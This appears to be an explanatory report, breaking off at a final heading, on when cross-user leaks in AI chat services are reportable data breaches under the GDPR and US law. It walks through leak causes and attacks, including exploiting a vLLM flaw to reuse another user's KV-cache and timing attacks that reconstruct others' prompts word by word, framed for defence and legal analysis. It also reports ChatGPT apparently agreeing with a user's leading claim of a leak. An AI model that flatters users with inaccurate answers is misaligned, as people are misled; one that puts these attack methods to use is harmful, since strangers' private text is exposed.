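# When a Cross-User Context Leak in an AI Service Is a Reportable Data Breach

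## What a cross-user leak is and what breach-notification laws ask

A cross-user leak happens when a fault in an AI service delivers one user's or customer's text to another. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for a recipe and get back part of a stranger's letter to a lawyer. Nobody has broken in, and the stranger may never find out. OpenAI said that a software bug in March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see titles from another active user's chat history.

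Breach-notification laws require organisations to tell regulators, business customers or the people concerned when certain kinds of data are lost or exposed. Legislators wrote most of these laws with stolen databases and lost laptops in mind, so applying them to a chatbot that has sent one user's answer to another takes some work.

### Contexts, sessions and tenants

A language model works from text that the service assembles for each request, called the context. It consists of the user's prompts, the model's earlier replies, any uploaded files, documents the service has retrieved from a database, and memories it has stored about the user. The service must resend the earlier messages with each new one, so the context grows and may hold a name, an employer and a medical history that the user typed an hour earlier. A single reply can reveal much of this, because models often restate facts from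 their context.

A session is the series of requests and replies that the service treats as one user's conversation. In a chat app, it usually depends on a login. For software that calls the model directly, a session may be a single request and its reply. A tenant is a customer that shares a provider's systems with other customers but whose data should stay separate from theirs. A clinic that buys access to a model is a tenant, but its patients are not, even though the context contains many facts about them.

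Providers run many tenants' requests through the same machines and caches because sharing them saves money and time. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that connect models to outside tools and data, describes the ideal as strict isolation of each user's prompts, history and retrieved documents. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this isolation a fundamental but often implicit assumption of such services. A working login does not guarantee isolation. In experiments reported in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), the serving software authenticated its clients correctly but still restored one tenant's stored conversation for another tenant in all 200 trials.

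### Consumer apps and business APIs

In a consumer chat app, the person typing has an account with the provider, so the provider has their email address and can write to them if something goes wrong.

An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software call the model. A business builds its own product on it and sends in its own customers' text. A patient whose notes pass through a clinic's transcription tool may never have heard of the model's provider. After a leak, the provider can see which tenant's requests got mixed up but may not know whose data they held. The clinic knows its patients but can't see the provider's logs.

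The chain can be longer still with an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which takes requests through a single API and passes them on to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that whether anyone logs a prompt sent this way, and who can read it, depends on those providers.

### Neighbouring kinds of incident

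In a hack, an intruder gets into a system and takes data on purpose. OpenRouter's customers learned of one such case in November 2026. Researchers at the security company Dragos had spent several months sending AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and a set of fake cloud credentials. When somebody tried to use the credentials, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, describes what they found as months of prompt theft. OpenRouter dropped three providers and notified all potentially affected customers, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

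An attacker can also produce the symptoms of a cross-user leak. Shi and colleagues exploited a known flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, to make it reuse the first request's data for everyone else. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and both got a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" Bob would not be able to tell this attack from an ordinary bug.

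A cross-user leak shows a particular text to someone who was not looking for it, whereas somebody has to find an unprotected online database to see what it holds. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) covers an example of the latter. The news site Cybernews found that a storage area belonging to the AI aggregator 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. No one had confirmed any malicious access.

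When a model repeats its training data, the text comes from training done before the conversation began, not from another user's live session. The output can still look like a cross-user leak if the provider trains on its users' chats.

Sometimes users publish the text themselves. When Claude conversations appeared in Google results in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that only chats that users had shared by link were affected.

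### Telling a leak from an invention

Models also invent material that can look exactly like another user's data. In 2026 a user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported a leak after asking about a serial-port problem on a Windows computer and getting back Mac file paths, command output and error logs, apparently from an unfamiliar project. Cursor's staff replied in the forum thread *Cross-session content leakage* that they had traced the request and found that it ran on one host under one user, with no other session mixed in. They said the model had invented the unfamiliar material, and that every foreign path had ended in an error such as "File not found".

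The file paths that failed on the user's computer prove little, because a real path from a stranger's computer would fail there too. The logs are better evidence, but the user could not see them. Staff conceded that a user cannot tell a hallucination from a real leak. They gave a similar answer in another thread, *Foreign code in agent response*, after checking that the whole chat belonged to a single account.

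Other reports remain unresolved for longer. cside's *AI API security* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells browser-security software, relays users' claims that on 5 June 2026 the Claude API gave them answers to other people's prompts. Anthropic's status page recorded "elevated errors" that afternoon. When the post appeared, Anthropic had not confirmed that any customer's data had reached another customer, and screenshots alone were not enough to establish whether this had happened.

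This report distinguishes throughout between confirmed misdeliveries and possible exposures. In a confirmed misdelivery, records show that a particular user's text went to another user. In a possible exposure, the fault could have sent text to another user, but no record shows whether it did. How many of each a provider finds depends partly on the fault and partly on how much the provider logs.

### Five questions

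Breach-notification laws differ a good deal in wording and reach, but anyone applying one has to answer roughly the same five questions.

1. Is it a breach? Some laws cover any unauthorised disclosure of personal data. Others require that somebody acquired it, or cover only data of listed types.
2. Is it serious enough? The notification threshold is the level of risk or harm, or the type of data, at which a duty to report begins. Below it, the organisation may still have to keep an internal record.
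3. Who must report? The company whose system failed is often a different one from the company that collected the data, and the law may give each of them a separate duty.
4. To whom? The candidates are a regulator, the business customer and the people whose data leaked. A law may set a higher threshold for telling individuals than for telling a regulator.
5. By when? Some laws count in hours or days. Others say only that notice must come without unreasonable delay.

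In principle these questions are answered in order, since an incident that is not a breach needs no deadline. But the time limit can run while engineers are still working out what happened, so the organisation may have to report before it has good answers to the first two. A contract can also entitle a business customer to prompt notice of any security incident, whether or not a statute requires it.

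### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* summarises the GDPR's definition of personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The definition isn't limited to a list of sensitive fields, so it covers a chat about a named colleague's divorce as well as a bank account number.

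A personal data breach is the event that can trigger a report. The definition, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*, starts from "a breach of security" and covers the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, including by accident. *Chapter I General provisions* sets out the same definition in the United Kingdom's version of the regulation.

The GDPR divides responsibility mainly between controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf, and a sub-processor does so for a processor. When a clinic runs patient notes through a model by API, the clinic is normally the controller and the model's provider is its processor. The provider is normally the controller for its own consumer app. Controllers must report a breach that meets the reporting threshold to a supervisory authority,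 the national data protection regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A controller becomes aware when it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data.

These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU member states agreed a position on simplifying data protection and cyber reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that they propose longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must notify. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the existing definition of personal data. Negotiations over the final text come next, and the present duties apply until legislators adopt one.

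### The American patchwork

Each US state has its own breach-notification law protecting its residents, so several laws can apply to one leak. No single national law covers all private companies. Most state laws list the types of data that count, typically a name combined with something like a Social Security number or the details needed to access a bank account. Some, including California's, also list medical information.

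Federal laws add requirements for particular sectors. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, applies to most clinics and health insurers and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. Separate rules apply to financial firms. As a result, sending a love letter with a name on it to the wrong person can be a personal data breach in Germany without being reportable in Ohio.

### An invented example

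The following case is invented, including its companies, clinics, people and figures.

A US provider with an Irish subsidiary runs a chat app and an API. One week, a change to a cache goes wrong. The cache stores recently used data so the system doesn't have to fetch or compute it again.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Monday, 09:00 | The cache change starts mixing sessions. |
| Monday, 11:00 | A user reports seeing a stranger's text. |
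| Monday, 15:00 | The provider reverses the change. |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | Logs show 12 confirmed misdeliveries and 1,900 possible exposures. |

Two clinics that use the API, one German and one Californian, account for 300 of the 1,900 possible exposures. One of the 12 confirmed misdeliveries contains a named German patient's diagnosis.

The fault was live for six hours. The provider received no complaints in the first two, and the report it received at 11:00 might have described a hallucination, like the ones at Cursor. The provider needed another 23 hours to get a count from its logs. The records do not show whether any text reached a stranger in the 1,900 possible exposures.

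The Irish subsidiary matters because a controller established in Ireland may be able to deal with a single lead authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Version 2 of Guidelines on personal data breach notification under GDPR* explains that a controller with no establishment in the EU has to report a breach to the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

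## How one user's text reaches another user

Users of an AI service share most of its hardware and software. The service keeps their data separate using such things as an account number on a request, a key on a cache entry, or a filter on a search. Most cross-user leaks start with an error in matching data to users, and where the error occurs largely determines what the recipient sees and what evidence remains. The ChatGPT leak of March 2023 is the best documented case because OpenAI published an account of the fault, which did not involve the language model.

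### A leftover answer

ChatGPT's servers keep often-needed user information in Redis, a fast in-memory store, so that they don't have to check the main database for every request. They communicate with Redis through a software library called redis-py, which keeps a pool of open connections, assigns one to each request and returns it to the pool afterwards. According to OpenAI, each connection behaves like two queues, with the server adding queries to one and taking replies from the other. The replies don't identify the queries they answer, so the library matches them by order alone.

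Suppose that Ann and Ben both have ChatGPT open.

1. Ann's request borrows a connection and sends a question asking for her chat titles.
2. Something cancels her request after the question has gone out but before the server has collected the answer.
3. The connection returns to the pool with Ann's titles still in it.
4. Ben's request borrows the same connection, sends its own question and collects the first answer waiting there, which is Ann's.

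In most cases Ben would have seen only an error, because the server could not use data of the wrong type. But if Ben had also requested chat titles, Ann's list would have been the right type and looked valid.

The bug occurred only if a request was cancelled at the wrong moment. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, and from then on every connection had a small chance of returning another user's data.

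Some subscribers' payment details also leaked, by two routes that left different evidence. OpenAI wrote that some subscription confirmation emails "were sent to the wrong users", who may still have them. It wrote only that details on the "Manage my subscription" page "might have been visible" to other users, and that page leaves no copy once the user closes it. OpenAI had to correlate several data sources to work out whom to notify. Its repairs included better logging and an extra check that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. If the server logs each failure of that check, it also has a record of the leaks the check prevented.

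### Replies that go to the wrong customer

A model's reply passes through similar infrastructure on its way to the customer. cside lists load balancers, request routers, gateways, queues, caches and connection pools, all of which serve many customers at once. A gateway may carry many customers' requests over one connection to the servers behind it. If its matching of replies to requests is off by one, each customer gets the answer to the previous customer's prompt.

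The recipient then sees a complete and fluent answer to another user's question. The model-side records look normal because the model answered every prompt correctly. Only a log kept at the gateway, or between the gateway and the customer, can show where each answer went.

Web caches can cause a leak without any request to the model. A content delivery network stores copies of web pages near readers so that the site doesn't have to rebuild each page for every visit. This is safe for a help page, but if a wrong setting lets the network store a page built for a logged-in user, the next visitor to the same URL may get that user's name and list of chats. The network's log may show when it served the stored copy and to which IP address. The AI company's server may have no record of the visit because the request never reached it.

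### Requests that share a calculation

Graphics processors are most efficient when they work on many requests together, so serving programs combine several users' prompts into a batch. Each prompt should keep its own row in the batch from start to finish. If the program mixes up the rows when it unpacks the results, a user gets a stranger's whole reply, much as with a faulty gateway. Information can also cross between rows during the calculation, in a form nobody would notice by reading the replies.

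*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) reports an automated check of 1,680 models for this kind of leak. The checker proved 361 of them free of it and found it in 269, where the cause was an operation that rounds numbers to save computation. The other 1,050 fell into neither group, so we can't tell from these figures how common the problem is.

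*Quantamination* (2026) explains how such rounding leaks information. Some serving programs can choose the rounding scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one user's unusually large value slightly changes everyone else's results. An attacker whose prompt is in the same batch can use these changes to infer properties of a stranger's input. The stranger's words don't appear in anyone's reply, and an ordinary log of prompts and replies would show nothing wrong. Choosing a separate scale for each token (a word or piece of a word) removes the leak. Many serving programs already do this because it is more accurate and efficient.

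The model also stores intermediate results for text it has already processed in a key-value (KV) cache. The serving program divides this cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. In the experiment that greeted Bob as Alice, Shi and colleagues replaced the table's lookup function with one that always returned the first request's blocks. They needed a security hole to do this, but an ordinary bug in the lookup could have the same effect. A log of Bob's session would contain a normal prompt and a strange reply, but nothing that led back to Alice unless it also listed the blocks.

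### Documents, memories and tools

Many business assistants search a collection of documents before they answer. The software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, stores the lists in an index and fetches the ones closest to the user's question, regardless of who owns the documents. If two law firms share an index, the best match for one firm's question about a lease may be the other firm's lease. Every search therefore needs a filter that limits it to the customer's own documents, and one feature that omits it is enough to cause a leak.

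This kind of leak is hard to spot because the model uses another user's document in an on-topic answer. The lawyer may notice only that a rent figure looks wrong. A log of retrieved documents is much better evidence than the reply, since each document's identifier can be traced to its owner.

*SerenAI* (2026), a proposed system design, uses separately scoped indexes to prevent cross-user leakage and calls for penetration tests, access reviews and isolation tests to prove that they work. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends that each request carry a token identifying its tenant, and that the model, the retriever and the cache each check the token before returning anything. These checks are useful even after the user has logged in, because a correct login does not prevent a leak, as Ben's case shows.

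Stored memories can delay a leak, and tool connectors can widen it. If the service saves a fact about Ann under Ben's account, the fact may appear in his session weeks later, when the fault has ended and the logs may have been deleted. A connector that uses Ann's credentials in Ben's session could expose her inbox to him. The useful records are the stored memory and its creation time in the first case, and the log of tool calls, with the account used for each, in the second.

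The restoration experiment in *The Illusion of Local Privacy* gives some idea of how many such faults go unnoticed. The restoration worked in every attempt, but the model disclosed the stranger's text in only 63% of them, so counting leaks by odd replies alone would have missed more than a third.

An assistant that runs code stores its files in a workspace. If the provider reuses that workspace for another user without wiping it, the new user's program can list the previous user's files. Anthropic says it runs claude.ai's code in an isolated container whose file system lasts only for the session. A leftover file is unusually good evidence because it has a name and a creation time, and its contents are not the model's paraphrase. Wiping the workspace prevents the leak but also deletes the copy an investigator would want.

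### What response times reveal

When two prompts begin with the same text, a serving program can process that opening once and reuse the result, which is called prefix caching. This saves the most computation when many prompts begin with the same long instructions. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains that a reply starts sooner if the opening is already in the cache, so when tenants share a cache, one tenant can tell from how quickly a reply starts whether somebody else has recently sent that text.

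An attacker can use this to guess another user's text piece by piece. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes an attacker who sends likely openings, measures the time until the first word comes back and extends the guesses that return quickly, for instance from "John" to "John Doe". If a secret has five words, with 1,000 candidates for each, guessing it whole could take 1,000⁵ attempts, or a million billion, while guessing it word by word takes at most 5,000. PromptPeek, a 2025 attack summarised in *Systematization of Knowledge*, reconstructs prompts one token at a time.

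*CacheSolidarity* also examined collections of real prompts and found substantial amounts of sensitive information that such an attack could recover. The signal appears in commercial APIs as well as on laboratory servers. *Mirage* (2026) cites an audit in which outsiders could tell from timing when a commercial service had reused a cached opening.

According to *CacheSolidarity*, several features of the system together determine how strong the signal is, and earlier research was wrong to treat these leaks as uniformly exploitable. Other customers' traffic adds noise, and *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) studies the point at which the signal becomes unreliable.

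The direct remedy is to stop sharing the cache between customers. Commercial APIs now limit each cache to an organisation, workspace or account, according to *Where the Savings Go*, and vLLM lets operators add a secret value to the cache keys so that one customer's entries never match another's. Separating the caches loses some of the savings. Work such as *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) tries to recover some of them by sharing only non-sensitive entries.

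When tenants share a cache, disguising the speed of a reply may not be enough to prevent a leak. *Where the Savings Go* found that when cached text saves time on one request, every request queued behind it is also served sooner. An eavesdropper can therefore measure the saving by timing an unrelated request of their own.

In a timing attack, the attacker infers the victim's text from response times, and the service never sends it to anyone. Delivery logs therefore can't record the leak, and the best trace is likely to be a long run of nearly identical requests from one account.

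### Reading the user reports

The recipient of a strange reply sees only the text, not the process that produced it. Several well-publicised reports show how little the text alone can prove.

Claims that the Claude API leaked customer data on 5 June 2026 spread through posts and screenshots. TechRound quotes Moritz Wallawitsch of RogoAI, who posted that "their API is leaking customer data", and reports that Anthropic was investigating. *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a screenshot in which Claude was writing an article about sport in Colombia for a user who had asked for something unrelated. Anthropic's incident report listed errors on five models between 15:08 and 18:27 UTC and did not mention exposed data, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption*.

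An error spike is consistent with a leak, because the redis-py fault also produced mostly errors, with an occasional wrong answer that looked valid. But an overloaded service produces errors too, and nobody has publicly matched the Colombian article to the customer who asked for it, so the user reports are still unconfirmed.

Odd text can also be real without coming from another user. In 2026 a Claude user asked the research feature about the causes of the First World War and found unrelated text in the page's heading, including a request for Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney. The user reported on noperator.dev that repeated attempts produced a long or irrelevant heading about 5–10% of the time. Anthropic replied that a display fault was exposing the feature's internal instructions, and that what looked like strangers' prompts were examples written by its staff. Other users could have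 tested that explanation by looking for the same prompts, since fixed examples should appear for more than one person and a stranger's live prompt probably would not.

Asking the model whether a leak occurred does not help, because it cannot access the provider's routing logs and often agrees with whatever the question suggests. The Daily Dot describes a woman who was planning her groceries when ChatGPT asked whether "Lindsey and Robert" needed help with their symposium. She asked whether her conversation had been mixed up with another account's, and ChatGPT appeared to agree that it had. According to the article, a leak was very unlikely, since other users had found that silence or unclear speech in voice mode can produce bizarre prompts.

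Unfamiliar conversations in a user's history sometimes come from someone else logging in to the account. The Decoder reports that a user named Whiteside found conversations in his ChatGPT history that weren't his, which looked like a repeat of the March 2023 bug. OpenAI later said that somebody had taken over his account and held the conversations there. Login records can distinguish the two explanations, because only a takeover leaves logins from unfamiliar places.

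*Session corruption and data leakage*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, is harder to dismiss because its details can be checked. The writer, an English speaker, opened the Android app and found ChatGPT partway through a sentence in German. When questioned, it gave a man's name, his workplace and emails he had recently drafted. A model can invent all of these, but if the man exists, he can say whether he wrote the emails. The writer planned to contact him, and the leak is unconfirmed until somebody reports his answer.

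### What records can prove

The best way for investigators to search the logs is by request identifier, a unique code that the service attaches to each request. *VPNCentral* advises API customers to store it with the model name, status code and time. An engineer can use the identifier to find the text that the model generated and compare it with the text that reached the user. If they differ, the fault occurred after the model generated the text. Otherwise, the engineer next checks the model's input, including any retrieved documents, memories and tool results. The engineer can also search other users' sessions from the same period for a distinctive phrase from the leaked text.

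| What the records show | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The odd passage also appears in another user's session, minutes earlier | Confirmed misdelivery, unless both users could have got it from a common source |
| The model generated one reply and the user received another | Delivery fault; a text search may find the owner |
| The context included a document belonging to another tenant | Missing filter or wrong credentials |
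| The model generated the passage from the user's own context, and no other session contains it | Invention or repeated training data |
| The fault was active, but the service kept no text or owner label | Possible exposure |

A match is stronger evidence when the passage is unusual. Two users can easily receive the same ten lines of sample code, but they are unlikely to receive the same letter to a landlord in Leipzig. The fourth row depends on how complete the logs are, since a search can't find text the provider has deleted.

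The replies from Cursor's staff vary widely by this standard. In *Potential leaked user prompts in weird reasoning*, a user saw what looked like a stranger's question about how to interpret the phrase "it is not hard to verify that". Staff answered that user data is isolated, so this shouldn't be a leak, and suspected a hallucination or something in the user's project files. They passed the report on for investigation, but the thread closed without a result. Their first answer described how the system should work, but every leak in this section happens when a system doesn't work as intended.

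In *Foreign code in agent response*, an answer about the web framework Vue turned into a tutorial for a different framework halfway through, and the user compared it to "phone wiretapping". Staff checked the session's logs and said the model had inserted generic template code. The logs tied the chat to a single account, which is good evidence against mixed-up sessions. To rule out the reply being swapped between the server and the screen, someone would also have to compare the logged reply with the one the user saw.

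Providers can do some of this matching without keeping the text. For each reply, they can store the requesting and receiving accounts and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the text. If the fingerprint of what Ben received matches that of a reply generated for Ann, the provider has confirmed a misdelivery. An ordinary fingerprint works only for exact copies, so it would miss a reply in which the model paraphrased Ann's document.

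The invented provider with the two clinics could have got its figures from its log. For 12 requests, the log shows that the owner label on the delivered text differs from the account that received it. The other 1,900 requests used the faulty cache during the same six hours, but the log records only their time and account. If the provider had recorded owner labels for every request, it could have determined which of the 1,900 also received another account's text.

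### When the text is gone

Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store prompts and replies once it has answered. This protects old conversations from a later break-in, but it doesn't stop a gateway from swapping two replies in transit, because the service still has to handle the text to answer. Afterward, the provider may have no text left to compare, so it can't show whether a strange reply belonged to another customer or the model made it up.

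Shorter retention also shortens the time available to investigate a complaint. A forum thread from June 2026, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, discusses a 30-day rule for Anthropic's most capable models. Under such a rule, if a user reports a strange reply after six weeks, staff probably can no longer search for the text. On its report form, Cursor asks for a request identifier "with privacy disabled", which suggests its staff can see less when the privacy setting is on.

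Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes an Anthropic system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Misuse monitoring is meant to detect harmful requests, so it could miss a harmless reply sent to the wrong user. To detect that error, the provider would need a record of who received what, which it can keep as account numbers, times and fingerprints of the replies.

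Customers' own records can provide strong evidence of a leak, even when the provider has deleted everything, if one business has saved the strange reply and another has saved the prompt it answers. But neither business knows the other exists, and the provider may be the only party able to put them in touch.

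## When a leak counts as a personal data breach

Under the GDPR, a cross-user leak is reportable only if it meets the definition of a personal data breach in Article 4(12). The controller must keep an internal record of every breach, even one that poses too little risk to report.

Article 4(12) describes "a breach of security leading to" the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" that data. The data may be stored, in transit or processed in any other way.

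### The definition, phrase by phrase

A "breach of security" can be accidental, because the GDPR's security duties cover accidents as well as attacks. They require measures that keep data away from people who shouldn't have it, such as the check OpenAI added after March 2023 to make sure that cached data belongs to the user requesting it. If a check like this is missing and a user receives someone else's text, the provider's security has failed, even without an attack. A company that deliberately sells its users' chats may be breaking the law, but the sale is not a breach of security because its systems sent the data where the company intended.

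"Leading to" means that the failure must have caused one of the listed results, so a flaw that caused none of them is a vulnerability, not a breach.

A disclosure is unauthorised if the recipient was not entitled to see the particular data, even if they were entitled to use the service. In March 2023, for example, ChatGPT users who had logged in correctly saw the titles of strangers' chats. Disclosure happens when the service delivers the text, whether or not the recipient reads it.

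Because the definition covers data in transit, a provider with a zero-retention agreement can suffer a breach too.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that a breach can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Most cross-user leaks affect confidentiality. If a service saves Ann's illness as a memory in Ben's account, it may also have damaged the integrity of Ben's record.

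### EDPS v SRB

Leaked text often doesn't name anyone, and the difficult question is then whether it counts as personal data. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) (EDPS v SRB).

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the SRB invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It gave each comment a random 33-digit code and passed 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to names. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised, because linking them to a person takes extra information that is kept separately. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

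The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, argued that pseudonymised data are always personal because the key exists, but the court disagreed. The comments were still personal data for the SRB, which held the key. They might not be for Deloitte, as long as it could neither undo the coding nor work out who wrote them by other means, such as cross-checking.

However, the SRB lost on the duty to inform people. The court judged that duty from the SRB's standpoint when it collected the comments, so it didn't matter what Deloitte could do with the codes. For other duties, the right standpoint depends on the circumstances of the processing. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another.

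The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the courts interpret that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

### Whose standpoint?

Suppose a fault sends Ben a transcript from Ann's account, and the transcript doesn't mention her name. The provider knows whose it is, but Ben doesn't. If only Ben's knowledge counts in deciding whether the transcript is personal data, there may have been no breach.

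Ben's standpoint has some merit, because he is the one who might misuse the text, and he can do Ann little harm if he can't connect it with her. But a controller owes the duty to report a breach, like the duty in EDPS v SRB, because of its relationship with the people whose data it holds. Using Ben's standpoint would also require a provider to find out what a stranger knows before it could tell whether it had suffered a breach.

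In a closely related British case, the Court of Appeal (2026) held that a controller has to safeguard information if a person is identifiable to the controller. Attackers had taken payment card data from the electronics retailer DSG. The court reversed the Upper Tribunal, which had held that this was not unauthorised processing of personal data if the attackers couldn't identify the cardholders. 3PB's barristers' note *DSG Retail Limited v Information Commissioner* (2026) adds that it is then unnecessary to ask whether the data are also personal in the third party's hands. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, and it applied a 1998 statute on security, not the GDPR's rules on notification. But the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, in Article 4(12), also starts from a failure of security, so the reasoning carries over well.

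A leaked transcript is probably personal data if either the controller or the recipient can identify somebody from it. In EDPS v SRB, the court repeated that impersonal data can become personal when a controller makes them available to someone who can identify the person concerned. The EDPB's consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), includes friends, colleagues, neighbours and unauthorised recipients among those whose knowledge may count. If an incident makes people identifiable, the organisation has to check whether it must notify.

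The EDPB also takes the controller's standpoint when judging whether a processor's data is personal. A model provider that handles a clinic's notes therefore can't exclude them from the definition of personal data just because it doesn't know who the patients are.

The member states agreed to keep the existing definition of personal data, rejecting a narrower one proposed by the European Commission. According to White, data that somebody could use to identify an individual would not necessarily have counted as personal under the Commission's proposal. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position.

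### Text with no account name

From the controller's standpoint, most consumer chats are easy to classify as personal data, because a text is information about an identifiable user if the provider can look up which account it came from. Chats are also full of opinions, which the court's press release on EDPS v SRB, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), describes as "necessarily closely linked" to the person who holds them.

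Strictly speaking, this definition makes nearly everything personal data if the provider can link it to a user, even a request to convert 40 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. The provider still doesn't have to report a leak of such a request to regulators, because the leak poses too little risk.

The case is harder when the provider cannot trace a text to an account, because it has deleted the link or never had one. The contents alone then have to identify somebody. The EDPB gives the example of a street where several people wear black suits and several walk dogs, but only one person does both. Details in a transcript can combine in the same way, and the more there are, the more likely the combination is to be unique. "I'm a pharmacist" identifies nobody, but a neighbour may recognise the person who wrote "I'm the only night pharmacist in town, and I've just had twins".

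The EDPB cautions against relying on a recipient's lack of motivation to identify the writer, for example because they were only looking for a recipe, since motives change and people also identify others by accident. Data is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero.

### Other people and business secrets

A chat about a colleague's divorce contains personal data about someone who may never have used the chatbot. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so the user may be free to write it, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides the chatbot.

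The provider may be unable to identify someone mentioned in the leaked text, such as "Katrin from accounts". This rarely determines whether the leak is a personal data breach, because the text is usually also personal data about the account holder. It matters more when the provider has to work out whom to warn.

A valuable chemical formula is not personal data. The GDPR protects people, so a company whose secret has leaked to a competitor has to rely on its contract or on trade secrets law. But business files may also contain personal data. Source code, for example, often includes its authors' names and email addresses. The EDPB points out that a car's service record can become information about the mechanic if somebody uses it to judge the mechanic's work. By the same reasoning, the sales figures for a region with one salesperson may be information about that salesperson. If a dataset mixes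 personal and other data and nobody handles them separately, the EDPB treats the whole dataset as containing personal data.

### A possible exposure

If the logs show that the service put Ann's text on Ben's screen, that is a disclosure even if Ben closed the window without reading it, although it may carry little risk. In 2024 the Court of Justice decided a similar case, a claim for damages against the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn. Staff had mistakenly handed one customer's credit papers to another and got them back within about half an hour. The court held that the first customer couldn't claim damages merely for fearing misuse if the other customer had demonstrably not learned what the papers contained. That limit applies to compensation, not to whether a misdelivery is a disclosure.

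The best argument for treating a possible exposure as a breach relies on the word "loss". The EDPB counts data as lost if they still exist but the controller has lost control of them, and a provider that mixed up sessions can't tell where its users' text went. In one of the EDPB's examples, a controller has to report the loss of an unencrypted USB stick even though it can't tell whether anyone has opened the files. The comparison is imperfect because the stick is certainly gone, while Ann's chat is still in her account and may never have gone anywhere else.

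The EDPB also gives a contrasting example, in which a web-hosting company finds an error that lets any user see any other user's account details. If there is no evidence that anyone exploited it, a notifiable breach may not have occurred, though the controllers probably have to record the incident or may have fallen short of their security duties.

This example also fits only partly, because somebody has to exploit a faulty permission, while a faulty cache can send text to strangers without anybody trying. A lack of evidence means little if the logs couldn't have recorded a misdelivery. It makes sense to treat possible exposures as part of a breach when the same fault is known to have misdelivered other text under the same conditions. If the fault was in the code but the conditions that trigger it never arose, there was no breach. For cases between these two, the EDPB's examples don't settle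 how likely a disclosure has to be.

### A flaw that a researcher found

Researchers often demonstrate cross-user flaws with accounts they set up themselves, such as Shi and colleagues' Alice and Bob accounts. If the researchers see only their own test data, no personal data have reached an unauthorised person. The hosting example then fits well, and the provider has a vulnerability to fix and document.

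A researcher who opens a real customer's chat to show that a flaw works can cause a personal data breach. The provider could argue that its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, authorised the access. That argument depends on the programme's terms, and many programmes forbid looking at other people's data. Deleting the text at once reduces the risk but doesn't undo the access.

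The provider also has to search its logs for earlier visitors, since the researcher may not have been the first to find the flaw.

### A timing signal

The definition of a personal data breach covers access as well as disclosure, and an attacker who reliably infers a fact through a timing attack has arguably gained access to it. The definition could therefore apply even if the provider argues that it disclosed nothing and that its shared cache worked as designed.

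The EDPB's draft on anonymisation has a test for inferences that helps here, although the EDPB wrote it for datasets. An inference counts if it concerns a single identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. One way to check the last condition is to compare what somebody could infer with and without the person's record. A cache hit clearly depends on the victim's text, because the reply would have started later if nobody had sent that text.

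The answer then depends on what the attacker has learned. If a fast reply shows only that some customer recently sent a common set of instructions, it identifies nobody. If it confirms that somebody has asked for help with John Doe's divorce petition, the attacker has learned something about John Doe, even without knowing who asked. Under the EDPB's test, that is an inference from personal data, and there is a good case for calling it a breach. A provider that knows only that such an attack is possible is in the same position as one that has heard from a researcher about a flaw that nobody has exploited.

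### An invention that matches a real person

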